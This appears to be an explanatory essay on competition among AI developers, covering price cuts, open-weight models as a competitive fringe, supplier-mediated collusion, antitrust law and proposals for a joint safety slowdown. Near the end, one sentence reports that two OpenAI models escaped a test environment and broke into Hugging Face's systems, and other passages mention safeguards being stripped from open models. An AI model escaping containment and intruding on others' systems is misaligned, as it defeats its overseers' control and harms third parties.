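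Anthropic and OpenAI soon undercut their own prices at the top of the market, the only place where restraint had seemed plausible. Fable and Astra both cost $10 for input and $50 for output, while prices for cheaper models fell. Three weeks after Fable 5.1 came out, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which Anthropic said performed as well at 40 percent of the input and output prices. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol less than four weeks after Astra, at a fifth of the price, and Woolf found the two models comparable. That release came only a week after GPT-6 Sol, which had disappointed users. Companies with a tacit understanding to limit quality would have had no reason to release better models so quickly.

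Outsiders cannot rule out a narrower kind of restraint, in which a developer holds back a stronger model because it expects its rivals to do the same. Price lists and benchmarks cover only the models on sale, and they leave out costs and private discounts. If Anthropic and OpenAI go public, as both plan to, their accounts will provide some of this information to the public and to each other.

### Will the price war last?

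One view is that investors are paying for a fight over market share that will end once some competitors give up. Korinek and Vipra report that in 2024 many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models, and some suspected they were lower. Frontier developers were still losing money in 2026. Goldstein and Salib attribute the losses to spending on research and growth, not to a failure of earlier investments. Either way, the developers depend on investors who are asking for proof of profit, and the stock market listings will increase that pressure.

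The price war is also bringing in little extra money. Kharazian found that businesses' spending on tokens stayed flat for two months even as their usage grew. The largest American cloud companies were on course to invest $800 billion in 2026, and Goldman Sachs expected another $1.1 trillion in 2027. When usage rises only as fast as prices fall, sellers process more tokens for the same revenue. If they all charged twice as much and sold half as many tokens, they would earn the same while running far fewer computers. Two months is too short to establish how demand responds to price, but if the pattern holds, the developers would have a lot to gain from competing less on price.

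The other view is that the rivalry will last because costs will keep falling, followers will keep catching up within months, and customers will still be able to switch easily. Kharazian argues that technology usually gets cheaper as it spreads, and that investors who expect ever higher prices for better models are mistaken. On this view, a developer that raised its prices would lose customers to cheaper models even if its closest rival raised prices too.

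Both views fit the prices of 2026. Prices could distinguish between them if one of the leading developers ran short of money and dropped out. Collusion would then be easier, and prices might rise even as the cost of running the models continued to fall. If prices kept falling instead, the survivors would still be competing, or cheaper suppliers would be forcing them to cut prices.

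## Can open-weight models and cheap entrants undo an accommodation?

If the leading developers stopped competing, customers could still turn to cheaper suppliers outside the group, as oil buyers turned to independent companies with Libyan wells. Economists call such suppliers a competitive fringe, meaning small or low-cost sellers that take the market price as given and expand when the leaders raise it. In AI, the fringe is mainly companies that run open-weight models for paying customers. Competition among these hosts pushes the price of each model toward the cost of running it.

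### How a fringe limits the leaders' price

Suppose buyers want 100 − P units at price P, and the leaders can produce each unit for 10. If the leaders act as one and face no outside competition, their profit is (P − 10)(100 − P). Profit is zero at a price of 10, where they make nothing on each sale, and at 100, where they sell nothing. The curve is symmetrical, so profit peaks halfway between, at 55.

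If a fringe now supplies P − 20 units, it sells nothing at or below a price of 20, because even its lowest-cost members have costs that high, and it sells more as the price rises. The leaders can sell only what the fringe leaves, which economists call residual demand: (100 − P) − (P − 20) = 120 − 2P. This reaches zero at a price of 60, so the leaders' profit now peaks at 35, halfway between their unit cost of 10 and 60. If the fringe supplies 3(P − 20) instead, residual demand is 160 − 4P, which reaches zero at 40, and the leaders' best price falls to 25.

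| Fringe supply | Residual demand | Leaders' price | Leaders' sales | Fringe sales | Leaders' profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 − P | 55 | 45 | 0 | 2,025 |
| P − 20 | 120 − 2P | 35 | 50 | 15 | 1,250 |
| 3(P − 20) | 160 − 4P | 25 | 60 | 15 | 900 |

Both fringes sell 15 units, between a fifth and a quarter of the market, but the second keeps the price 10 lower. The leaders set their price according to how many more customers they would lose by raising it. A fringe that supplied 7(P − 20) would keep the price at 20 without selling anything. A small market share therefore doesn't prove that a fringe is weak.

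However, a fringe does not necessarily break up collusion. For two identical leaders, the critical discount factor is still 0.50, because the fringe shrinks the gain from undercutting and the profit from colluding in the same proportion. The leaders still charge more than 10, the price they would reach by competing with each other.

### The size of the AI fringe

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) studied usage on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Closed models handled about 80 percent of the tokens and earned 96 percent of the revenue, at about six times the price of open models. Sixteen hosts offered the open model DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Open models scored about 90 percent as high as closed ones on a test of graduate-level science questions. Open models took an average of 27 weeks to match the best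 closed model on that test in the first half of 2024, and 13 weeks a year later.

Nagle and Yue then asked what would happen if every customer using a closed model switched, where possible, to an open one that was cheaper and at least as good. Average prices would fall by more than 70 percent. Extrapolating from OpenRouter, which handled just under 1 percent of the market, they estimated the savings at about $25 billion for 2025. That figure assumes customers care only about price and test scores.

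Open models have gained much traffic since then. They handled 56 percent of tokens on a gateway run by the software company Vercel in August 2026, up from 13 percent in April, according to Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. In October the German technology site heise online (2026) put their share above 70 percent. Large companies have adopted them more slowly. Blake (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*, reports a rise from 7.3 percent in July to 30.9 percent in November among business customers of the data company Databricks. Neither platform represents the whole market, and Databricks counts only models that it hosts itself for this measure.

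OpenRouter's traffic has changed just as much. In the week ending November 22, six of its nine most used models were Chinese, and those six handled 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). A year earlier, only one of the top nine was Chinese. These figures group models by country, so they are only a rough guide to the use of open-weight models.

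Revenue has moved much less. Open models took only 14 percent of spending on Vercel's gateway in August, which implies that an average closed token cost nearly eight times as much as an open one. Anthropic alone took 64 percent, and its share had been at least 61 percent every month since December. The open models were evidently winning high-volume work that paid little. There are signs that they have begun to win better-paid work too. Liu (2026), in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*, reports that Moonshot's open Kimi K3.1 Pro took 10 percent of OpenRouter spending on writing code in November, second to Claude Opus 5.5, which took 22 percent.

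Estimates of the price gap between open and closed models depend on which models and prices are compared. Demirer and colleagues found that open models were about 90 percent cheaper in 2025 than closed models with the same test scores. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 models on OpenRouter, found that the median list price of closed models was 5.6 times that of open ones in November 2026. It found no measurable change in the gap since 2023, but it did not adjust for quality or for how much customers used each model.

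Customers as a group are nevertheless paying less per token. The average price of paid tokens on OpenRouter fell 83 percent between early January and mid-November 2026, while usage rose 44-fold and spending 7.6-fold, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). The move to cheaper models and the leaders' own price cuts could both have contributed.

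The best open-weight models trail closed ones by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap from the date when a closed model on public sale first reached the best open model's score on a general index. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap is wider in computer security, where the evaluation group Epoch AI put the best open model six to seven months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

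Cloutier and colleagues argue that the gap between leading and open models moves in cycles. A leading developer finds a new way to make models more useful and jumps ahead, and the others then work out how. Across the three cycles they identify, the time open models took to catch up roughly halved from each cycle to the next. Three cycles are not many to extrapolate from, and the next jump could be harder to copy.

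### Why do buyers pay more?

In the fringe model, buyers see no difference between the products, so nobody would pay six times as much for one of them. But a buyer may have good reason to pay more if mistakes are expensive. Suppose a coding task costs $6 on a closed model and $1 on an open one, and each failure wastes $100 of an engineer's time. The closed model is worth its price if it fails at least five percentage points less often.

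In such a market, the fringe limits how much more the leaders can charge for better models. If the closed models failed 20 percentage points less often, leaders acting as one could charge up to $21 for the task before the customer switched to the open model. Competition between the leaders would push the price back toward their costs. Collusion would be most profitable on difficult work, where the leaders' advantage is largest. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers used models close to the frontier, while customers used much weaker models for translation and role-play. OpenAI's July 2026 price cut, which was deepest on its cheapest model, fits this pattern.

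Test scores can also miss differences that matter at work. Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody used DeepSeek's celebrated January 2025 model, R1, for economically valuable work. Buyers may also trust a familiar brand more, or avoid Chinese models for political or security reasons. Nagle and Yue list explanations like these but could not separate their effects.

Switching costs seem to matter for some uses and not for others. The food delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but that it could switch away from most of the others (IANS, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*, 2026). Models on Vercel's gateway have a half-life of only six weeks (Cawley, *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, 2026). But many customers who change models stay with the same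 developer. When nine in ten teams using Anthropic's Fable 5 cut back on it last summer, more of them moved to Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5 than to any other model.

The most direct evidence on substitution comes from a student thesis at New York University, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026). It estimated that a 10 percent increase in the price of one closed product raised demand for another closed product by about 1.3 percent, and demand for an open product by less than 0.1 percent. Demand for a product, closed or open, was about 15 times more responsive to the price of another product in the same category than to the price of one in the other category.

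Collusion would raise many closed prices at once, leaving customers fewer closed alternatives. Even so, if the prices of ten closed products all rose by 10 percent, Lisk's estimates imply that demand for a typical open one would rise by less than 1 percent in total. In the model above, open products would be a fringe whose sales barely respond to the leaders' price. But the estimates have weaknesses. List prices hardly moved, so Lisk had to combine models into broader products and infer much of the price variation from changes in what customers bought. The data also end in February 2026, before traffic to open models surged. That surge shows that customers will move when open models improve, but not how many would move if closed models became more expensive.

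### What could weaken the fringe

Open weights are of little use without chips and memory to run them. Suppose the fringe that would supply 3(P − 20) can get enough hardware for only 10 units. Once it has sold those, it cannot respond to a higher price, and the leaders face a demand of 90 − P. Their best price rises from 25 to 50, almost as high as with no fringe. A shortage of chips or memory would therefore protect colluding developers even if open models were as good as theirs, provided the colluding developers had secured enough hardware.

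Open models could also fall further behind if their developers lost access to the leaders' outputs. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, and Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this on an industrial scale. Critics reply, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, that distillation is a standard technique and that Anthropic itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. How much the fringe depends on distillation is uncertain. If it depends heavily, the leaders could weaken the fringe by blocking suspicious accounts or keeping their best models off the market.

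Chinese developers might stop releasing their best weights. Two committees of the US House of Representatives raised this possibility in November 2026, in an inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese open models (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report* announcement, 2026). One of them, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), says leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with state support. Some new licenses already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models.

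Nobody can recall weights that others have already downloaded. But models in this market lose half their users in six weeks, so an old model would soon stop restraining prices except for simple work. Without new Chinese models, customers would have to rely on American open models, which are about three months further behind on Raschka's measure.

### Security measure or entry barrier?

Governments could weaken the fringe too. The House committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, made 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building an American open-weight alternative (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The chairmen present the limits as a security measure and compare Chinese models to Huawei's telecommunications equipment, which American carriers bought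 because it was cheap and Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, agrees that companies will ignore security to save money.

The committees also point to hacking. In September an American developer reported that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Anyone can strip the safeguards from an open model for a few thousand dollars. In South Korea, an attacker who broke into several large banks this autumn reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

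Others see such limits as a barrier to competition. In the state-run Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese industry experts said in August that the inquiry was politically driven and would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser in Washington, makes a similar argument about domestic rules in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Miller argues that only rich companies could afford the testing, and compares the plan to drug companies designing an approval process so costly that it keeps generics off the market.

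The leading developers disagree about restricting open-weight models. In July Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, led by Nvidia's chief executive, that urged Washington not to restrict them. Anthropic did not sign, though Amodei called less capable open models "a public good" and said that banning American companies from using Chinese ones would do little to stop hostile governments or criminals. The two signatures are only weak evidence against a joint effort by the leaders to suppress the fringe, because signing a letter commits a company to little and both companies have their own interests in open models. Google's cloud business hosts them, and OpenAI has released some.

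A restriction can both improve security and raise prices, so its security benefit has to justify any increase in prices. Barring Chinese models from power grids and defense contracts addresses the danger of hidden behavior in important systems and leaves most of the market open. It does not stop attackers, who can download the weights anyway. A general ban on business use would do more damage to competition. Airbnb, for example, runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers, and the committees accept that this substantially reduces the risk of sending data directly to China.

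The timing of a restriction also matters. If it cut the fringe's supply in the example from 3(P − 20) to P − 20 before American open models could fill the gap, the leaders' price would rise from 25 to 35. The chairmen's proposal for an American alternative would reduce that increase. So would the bill described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), which would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones.

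### Systems that are not for sale

Even a strong fringe competes only with what the leaders sell. Raschka counts his 93 days from the date a closed model became publicly available, and he notes that developers may have reached the same score earlier with private models. If a developer used a system internally for six months before releasing it, an open model that matched it three months after release would be nine months behind the developer. Outsiders also cannot distill an unreleased model, because they cannot query it.

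Fringe competitors cannot win customers from a developer that keeps its strongest system for its own research or lends it to a government. Cheap open models would keep translation and routine programming affordable, but they would not stop a few companies and states from using much stronger systems to gain wealth or political power, or from agreeing to leave one another alone while they did so. The Mythos case suggests that outsiders can catch up with an unreleased model within months, at least in hacking. Whether that is soon enough depends on what the model's owner can do in the meantime.

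## Could chip makers and cloud providers coordinate the AI developers they supply?

Developers of open and closed models buy computing power from many of the same companies. A shared supplier could help them limit competition even if they never spoke to one another. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the supplier (or a large customer) as the hub and the competitors as the spokes.

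Suppose the two petrol stations buy fuel from the same wholesaler. The wholesaler could offer each owner good terms for charging €1.70 and mention that the other has already accepted. It could also warn one owner when the other gives secret rebates, and deliver late to whichever cuts the price. The owners would then have a common plan and a way to catch cheating, the two things rivals find hardest to arrange without talking. Because they communicate through the wholesaler, this is explicit collusion even if they have never met.

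### What the courts require

A supplier may lawfully sign similar contracts with many competitors. To prove a hub-and-spoke conspiracy in the United States, a plaintiff must show that the competitors also had an understanding among themselves (the "rim"), beyond their separate contracts with the supplier.

The competitors need not have spoken to each other, as the Supreme Court made clear in *Interstate Circuit* (1939). The manager of two Texas cinema chains wrote to eight film distributors, asking each to make cheaper cinemas charge at least 25 cents for later showings of its main films and stop including them in double bills. The letter named all eight recipients, so each knew the others had received the same request. A distributor that complied alone risked losing business. The distributors did most of what the manager asked, and the Court inferred an agreement among them.

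The evidence of a rim was clearer in *Toys "R" Us* (2000). The retailer wanted toy makers to stop selling popular toys to warehouse clubs, which were undercutting it. No toy maker wanted to give up those sales while its competitors kept theirs, so Toys "R" Us relayed assurances among them. It also passed on complaints when a toy maker broke the arrangement.

Apple played a similar part in e-books. Amazon was selling many new titles for $9.99, which the large publishers thought was too low. Before launching the iPad in 2010, Apple offered five of them contracts that let publishers set the price and gave Apple 30 percent. The contracts also required publishers to match any lower price at another store. If Amazon sold a book for $9.99, the publisher had to sell it for $9.99 at Apple too, so every publisher that signed had a strong reason to take control of Amazon's prices. None wanted to confront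 Amazon alone, so Apple kept each informed about how many others were signing, and prices rose. In 2015 an appeals court ruled, by two votes to one, that Apple had organized a conspiracy. *Jacobs Dissent* argued that when a company enables a cartel among its suppliers, courts should weigh the benefits and harms instead of condemning it automatically.

A hub does not have to dominate its market. Competition Policy International points out that Toys "R" Us and the Texas cinemas had considerable market power, whereas Apple, the hub in the e-books case, faced a dominant Amazon. But each hub had rivals to hurt: warehouse clubs for Toys "R" Us, cheaper cinemas for the Texas cinemas, and Amazon for Apple.

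### The suppliers that AI developers share

Nvidia had a 90 percent share of graphics processors in 2023, not counting the specialized chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. In 2025 Nvidia announced plans to invest in OpenAI and Anthropic. It also helps smaller cloud companies finance purchases of its chips, which could expose it to an antitrust suit, according to LeMagIT's *La menace d’un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026).

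The largest cloud companies now supply both of the leading independent developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) adds up the face value of contracts for AI computing power, and attributes $730 billion to OpenAI and $672 billion to Anthropic. Microsoft has about $300 billion of these contracts and Amazon has $248 billion, and each sells to both developers. Oracle also has about $300 billion, all from OpenAI. Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity.

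These suppliers are also investors. After OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, Microsoft held about 27 percent of the company. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Amazon values its position in Anthropic at $238.7 billion, more than twice what Anthropic has committed to spend with Amazon. Google also owns part of Anthropic. All three cloud companies develop their own models, as does SpaceX, which owns xAI and rents computing power to Anthropic.

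### What the authorities have found

The most detailed official account is the FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), which is based partly on internal company documents. It covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, in which Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion, and Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google, which had reportedly invested $8 billion and $2.55 billion. In return, the developers had agreed to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. Some cloud companies also gained a say in their partner's decisions or advance notice of important ones.

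At least one developer could not release a new model on its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud, and could not keep a substantially better version for its own customers. One cloud company wrote that it had also sought equal treatment on price. Such a clause would work somewhat like Apple's matching clause, making discounts more expensive because a developer that cut its own price would have to give the same cut to its partner's customers.

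The FTC staff worried that the partnerships could limit other developers' access to computing power, make it harder for the partners to switch suppliers, and give cloud companies sensitive information. They did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, who became the agency's chairman a few days later, dissented in part (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025).

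European authorities have mostly asked whether the investments count as mergers. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided in 2024 that it could not review Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic as mergers. It reached the same conclusion about Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2025, because Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 and had not since gained control. The European Commission also found that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI, though it then asked about exclusivity clauses. These decisions don't settle whether a supplier could coordinate several developers, because coordinating them does not require controlling any of them.

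More recent investigations focus on Nvidia. The US Justice Department is looking into its stakes in other firms and whether it pressured chip buyers (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). Officials are also asking whether buying Hugging Face, the site where developers share open models, would let Nvidia control an important distribution channel and harm its rivals. Such control would make Nvidia a hub for the competitive fringe as well as for the leaders. France's competition authority said in July that its own Nvidia investigation was almost complete (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). It also co-hosted a meeting of G7 competition agencies on AI inputs on December 4, according to its *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

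None of these inquiries has publicly reported that a chip maker or cloud company coordinated rival AI developers. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the companies' submissions to the FTC study ended in September 2024, before Microsoft and Amazon were each supplying both OpenAI and Anthropic, and the published report has many redactions.

### Passing on information

Cloud companies learn a great deal about the developers they supply. FTC staff found that at least one received its partner's customer counts and weekly revenue trends. Another described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" for future infrastructure needs. At least one partnership let employees of one company work inside the other. A cloud company that sells access to many developers' models can also see which models its customers use.

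This information would be most useful for sustaining restraint on research, where rivals otherwise learn that a developer has sped up only when it releases a new model. Suppose two developers are holding back, and one secretly orders enough chips for a much larger training run. If its rival finds out only when the model is released, and then needs two years to catch up, the defector's lead lasts two years. If their shared cloud company tells the rival a year before the release, the lead lasts one year. With interest at 10 percent and a 30 percent chance each year that an outsider's invention ends the game, two firms can sustain collusion only if the defector's lead lasts less than about 18 months, so the early warning would make the restraint sustainable.

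The FTC staff documented information passing from developers to their cloud partners, but not from those partners to other developers. A cloud company that leaked one customer's plans would risk losing the trust of all its customers. Google, however, competes directly with Anthropic, so anything it learns as Anthropic's supplier is already in a rival's hands. This may make Anthropic easier to copy as well as to police, and one company in the FTC study described the risk of cloud partners "cloning" a developer's research.

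Anthropic's stock market filing discloses some of its plans, including its minimum spending on computing power. But Anthropic blacked out chip prices, the revenue targets tied to Google's funding and the amounts of capacity tied to Amazon's, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The suppliers in those contracts know the figures, and OpenAI presumably does not.

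### Owning part of a rival

A company that owns part of a competitor loses some of what it gains by taking that competitor's customers. Google's stake in Anthropic is capped at 14.99 percent. Suppose Google holds the maximum, about 15 percent, and that cutting the price of its models would raise its own profit by $10 million but lower Anthropic's by $80 million. Google would lose $12 million through its stake, so it would not cut the price. If the same cut raised its own profit by $50 million, it would go ahead. This is not collusion, because Google's stake would deter the first cut even if Anthropic had no way to retaliate, but customers still pay more.

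A stake can make collusion easier too, but a one-way stake doesn't help much. If one of two equal firms owns 15 percent of the other, its critical discount factor falls from 0.50 to 0.43, because undercutting its rival would end the income from its stake. The rival has no stake in the first firm, so its critical discount factor stays at 0.50. The two can collude at a lower discount factor only if the rival gets more than half the market. If it gets 54 percent, the critical discount factor is 0.46 for both firms.

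The investors also have little power to make Anthropic compete less. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders will have 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters put to stockholders, and an independent trust will choose most of the board. Google's stake gives it a reason to compete less with Anthropic, but Google can't use its shares to vote for Anthropic to do the same.

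An investor in two rival developers gains if both become more profitable. But if its stakes are very unequal, it may gain more by helping one beat the other. An investor that owns 27 percent of one developer and 1 percent of another would gain $26 million if $100 million of profit moved from the second to the first.

### Withholding computing power

To punish a developer that stopped cooperating with the others, a supplier could cut off its computing power. The developer would struggle to replace it quickly. In 2023, some developers waited months to rent AI chips from the major clouds. OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019 and still seems to have been moving them 17 months later, according to the FTC staff.

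Breaking an existing contract would be expensive for the supplier, though. AIStockWire reports that Anthropic can end its agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. Losing Anthropic's payments would hurt some suppliers much more than others. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that Anthropic's yearly commitment equals 63 percent of SpaceX's revenue, but about 4 percent of the revenue of Google's parent company and 1.5 percent of Amazon's. SpaceX could hardly afford to punish Anthropic, even though xAI might benefit. Google and Amazon could afford to lose the payments, but they would damage their own investments in Anthropic.

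A supplier would be safer keeping its existing promises and refusing to make new ones. Nvidia or a cloud company could give a disfavored developer less of the next generation of chips and blame the shortage. Outsiders would have trouble telling this from ordinary rationing.

Investors can also withhold money. Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. Those targets seem to encourage Anthropic to compete harder, unless it can meet them by charging more.

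### Would suppliers want their customers to stop competing?

Suppliers usually earn more when the firms they supply compete, because those firms then charge lower prices and sell more. Suppose again that customers want 100 − P units of AI at price P. Each unit of AI requires one unit of computing power, which costs the supplier 10 to provide, and the developers have no other costs.

| Supplier's price | What the developers do | Price to customers | Units sold | Supplier's profit | Developers' profit |
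|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Compete | 40 | 60 | 1,800 | 0 |
| 40 | Collude | 70 | 30 | 900 | 900 |
| 20 | Compete | 20 | 80 | 800 | 0 |
| 20 | Collude | 60 | 40 | 400 | 1,600 |

When the supplier charges 40, collusion among the developers halves the supplier's profit. Even if it owned all the developers, its total profit would only return to the 1,800 it earns when they compete. A supplier with no serious competitors can earn more by raising its own price to 55 and letting the developers compete. It then earns 2,025, the most anyone could make from this market.

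When competition keeps the supplier's price down to 20, a supplier that owns more than a quarter of the developers can gain from a truce among them, because its share of their profit makes up for the lost sales. By this reasoning, Nvidia has little to gain from a truce among its customers as long as its margins are high. A cloud company with thin margins and large stakes in several developers would have more to gain. Microsoft is not in that position, because it owns 27 percent of OpenAI but far less of the rest of the industry.

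The suppliers' recent conduct mostly fits the view that they profit from the race. *The Information*'s "How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months" reports that Anthropic's suppliers include SpaceX and Google, which both have competing models. Nvidia backs Reflection AI, which makes open models, and helps finance smaller cloud companies, which give developers more places to rent chips. New customers make Nvidia less dependent on a few large ones.

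A supplier would have a stronger motive to organize developers against one of its own rivals, as Toys "R" Us did with toy makers. A chip maker could ask each developer not to buy a competitor's chips and assure it that the others had agreed. A cloud company could do the same to keep the best models off a competing cloud. Developers would then have fewer suppliers to choose from and might pay more for computing power, while still competing fiercely for customers.

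Developers can protect themselves by using several suppliers or designing their own chips. Google trains its models on its own chips, and OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would develop its own with Broadcom, a chip company. But developers that move away from Nvidia can end up sharing another supplier. Broadcom also leases chips to Anthropic and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of rent.

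## Do safety forums and joint slowdowns make collusion easier?

AI developers already meet to discuss safety, so they don't need a supplier to carry messages between them. Some of their leaders also want to slow their research together until they understand its dangers better. In a joint slowdown, each developer would want the same arrangements that a cartel depends on: proof that the others had slowed down, an early warning if one sped up again, and a penalty for cheating.

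Suppose four developers earn a total of $100 billion a year while they all hold back, and split it equally. With interest at 10 percent and a 30 percent chance each year that an outsider's invention ends the arrangement, a developer that keeps its word can expect profits worth about $69 billion today. If one secretly speeds up and the others need a year to respond, it earns the whole $100 billion that year, so cheating is more profitable than holding back. An inspector who cut the response time to seven months would make cheating less profitable. A $50 billion fine that the cheat had to pay at the end of the year would do the same, even without an inspector.

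The figures are the same whether the developers are holding back a dangerous model or a cheap one. But a developer that fears an accident has less to gain from speeding up than one that cares only about profit, so a sincere pause should need less enforcement than a cartel.

Talking also helps rivals settle on a plan, as chat experiments by Fonseca and colleagues showed. Participants in those experiments could discuss output freely, but engineers sharing information about a cyberattack don't need to mention prices or launch dates. The risk of collusion from a safety forum therefore depends on what its members tell one another.

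### What developers already share

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about flaws that could defeat a model's safeguards, threats such as attempts to break into or manipulate a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

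The Forum has no exemption from antitrust law, so its members are subject to the same rules as members of any other trade association. They may exchange information for a legitimate purpose. If they exchange current prices or future plans, a court can treat the exchange as evidence of a wider agreement, or find the exchange itself illegal if it weakens competition.

Rivals learn almost nothing about prices from a warning that criminals have found a way around a model's safeguards. News of a dangerous capability is more sensitive because it may reveal what an unreleased model can do and roughly how far along its developer is. Rivals who were secretly holding back research would want that information to catch anyone who sped up.

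European carmakers turned a legitimate technical forum into a cartel. Engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group met regularly to develop a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a urea solution. In July 2021 the European Commission found that the companies had also used the meetings to agree on the size of the tanks and how far a car should travel between refills. Each company learned from this that the others would not clean exhaust better than the law required, although all had the technology to do so. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million but did not fine Daimler, which had revealed the cartel.

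The carmakers had treated a legal minimum as a maximum, without fixing car prices. AI developers who agreed on a common safety standard could do the same. But the Commission accepted some of the carmakers' joint work, such as a standard filler neck for the tanks, so an authority can permit one part of a technical collaboration and punish another.

### From a conditional offer to a lawsuit

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research arm on AI's effects on society, published an essay on AI systems that design their own successors. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) summarizes the essay's closing offer, in which Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. The pause would have to include well-resourced developers in several countries, who would need to agree on what triggers it,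 what lifts it, and who decides. The writer Robin Sloan, who welcomed the offer, quotes a longer extract in which Anthropic also promised to work on systems that would stop a bad actor from using a slowdown to "jump ahead in secret".

If a petrol station owner announced that he would raise his price once the station across the road did, competition authorities would call it an invitation to collude. Anthropic's offer was also conditional on its rivals' actions, but it concerned a danger to the public, and the verification system that would have put it into effect did not exist.

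On July 28, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,324 signatures by the count quoted in Willison (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask any company to slow down immediately. OpenAI had recently disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems.

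Amodei went further on September 12. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and commitments. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei accepted that some of this coordination is "legally challenging" and would need government support.
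- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied in agreement the same day, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Parekh (2026) notes approvingly in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had opposed a slowdown two days earlier. A chip maker earns more when its customers race, though Huang may have had other reasons.

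Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for certain safety conversations. On September 14 Altman said OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

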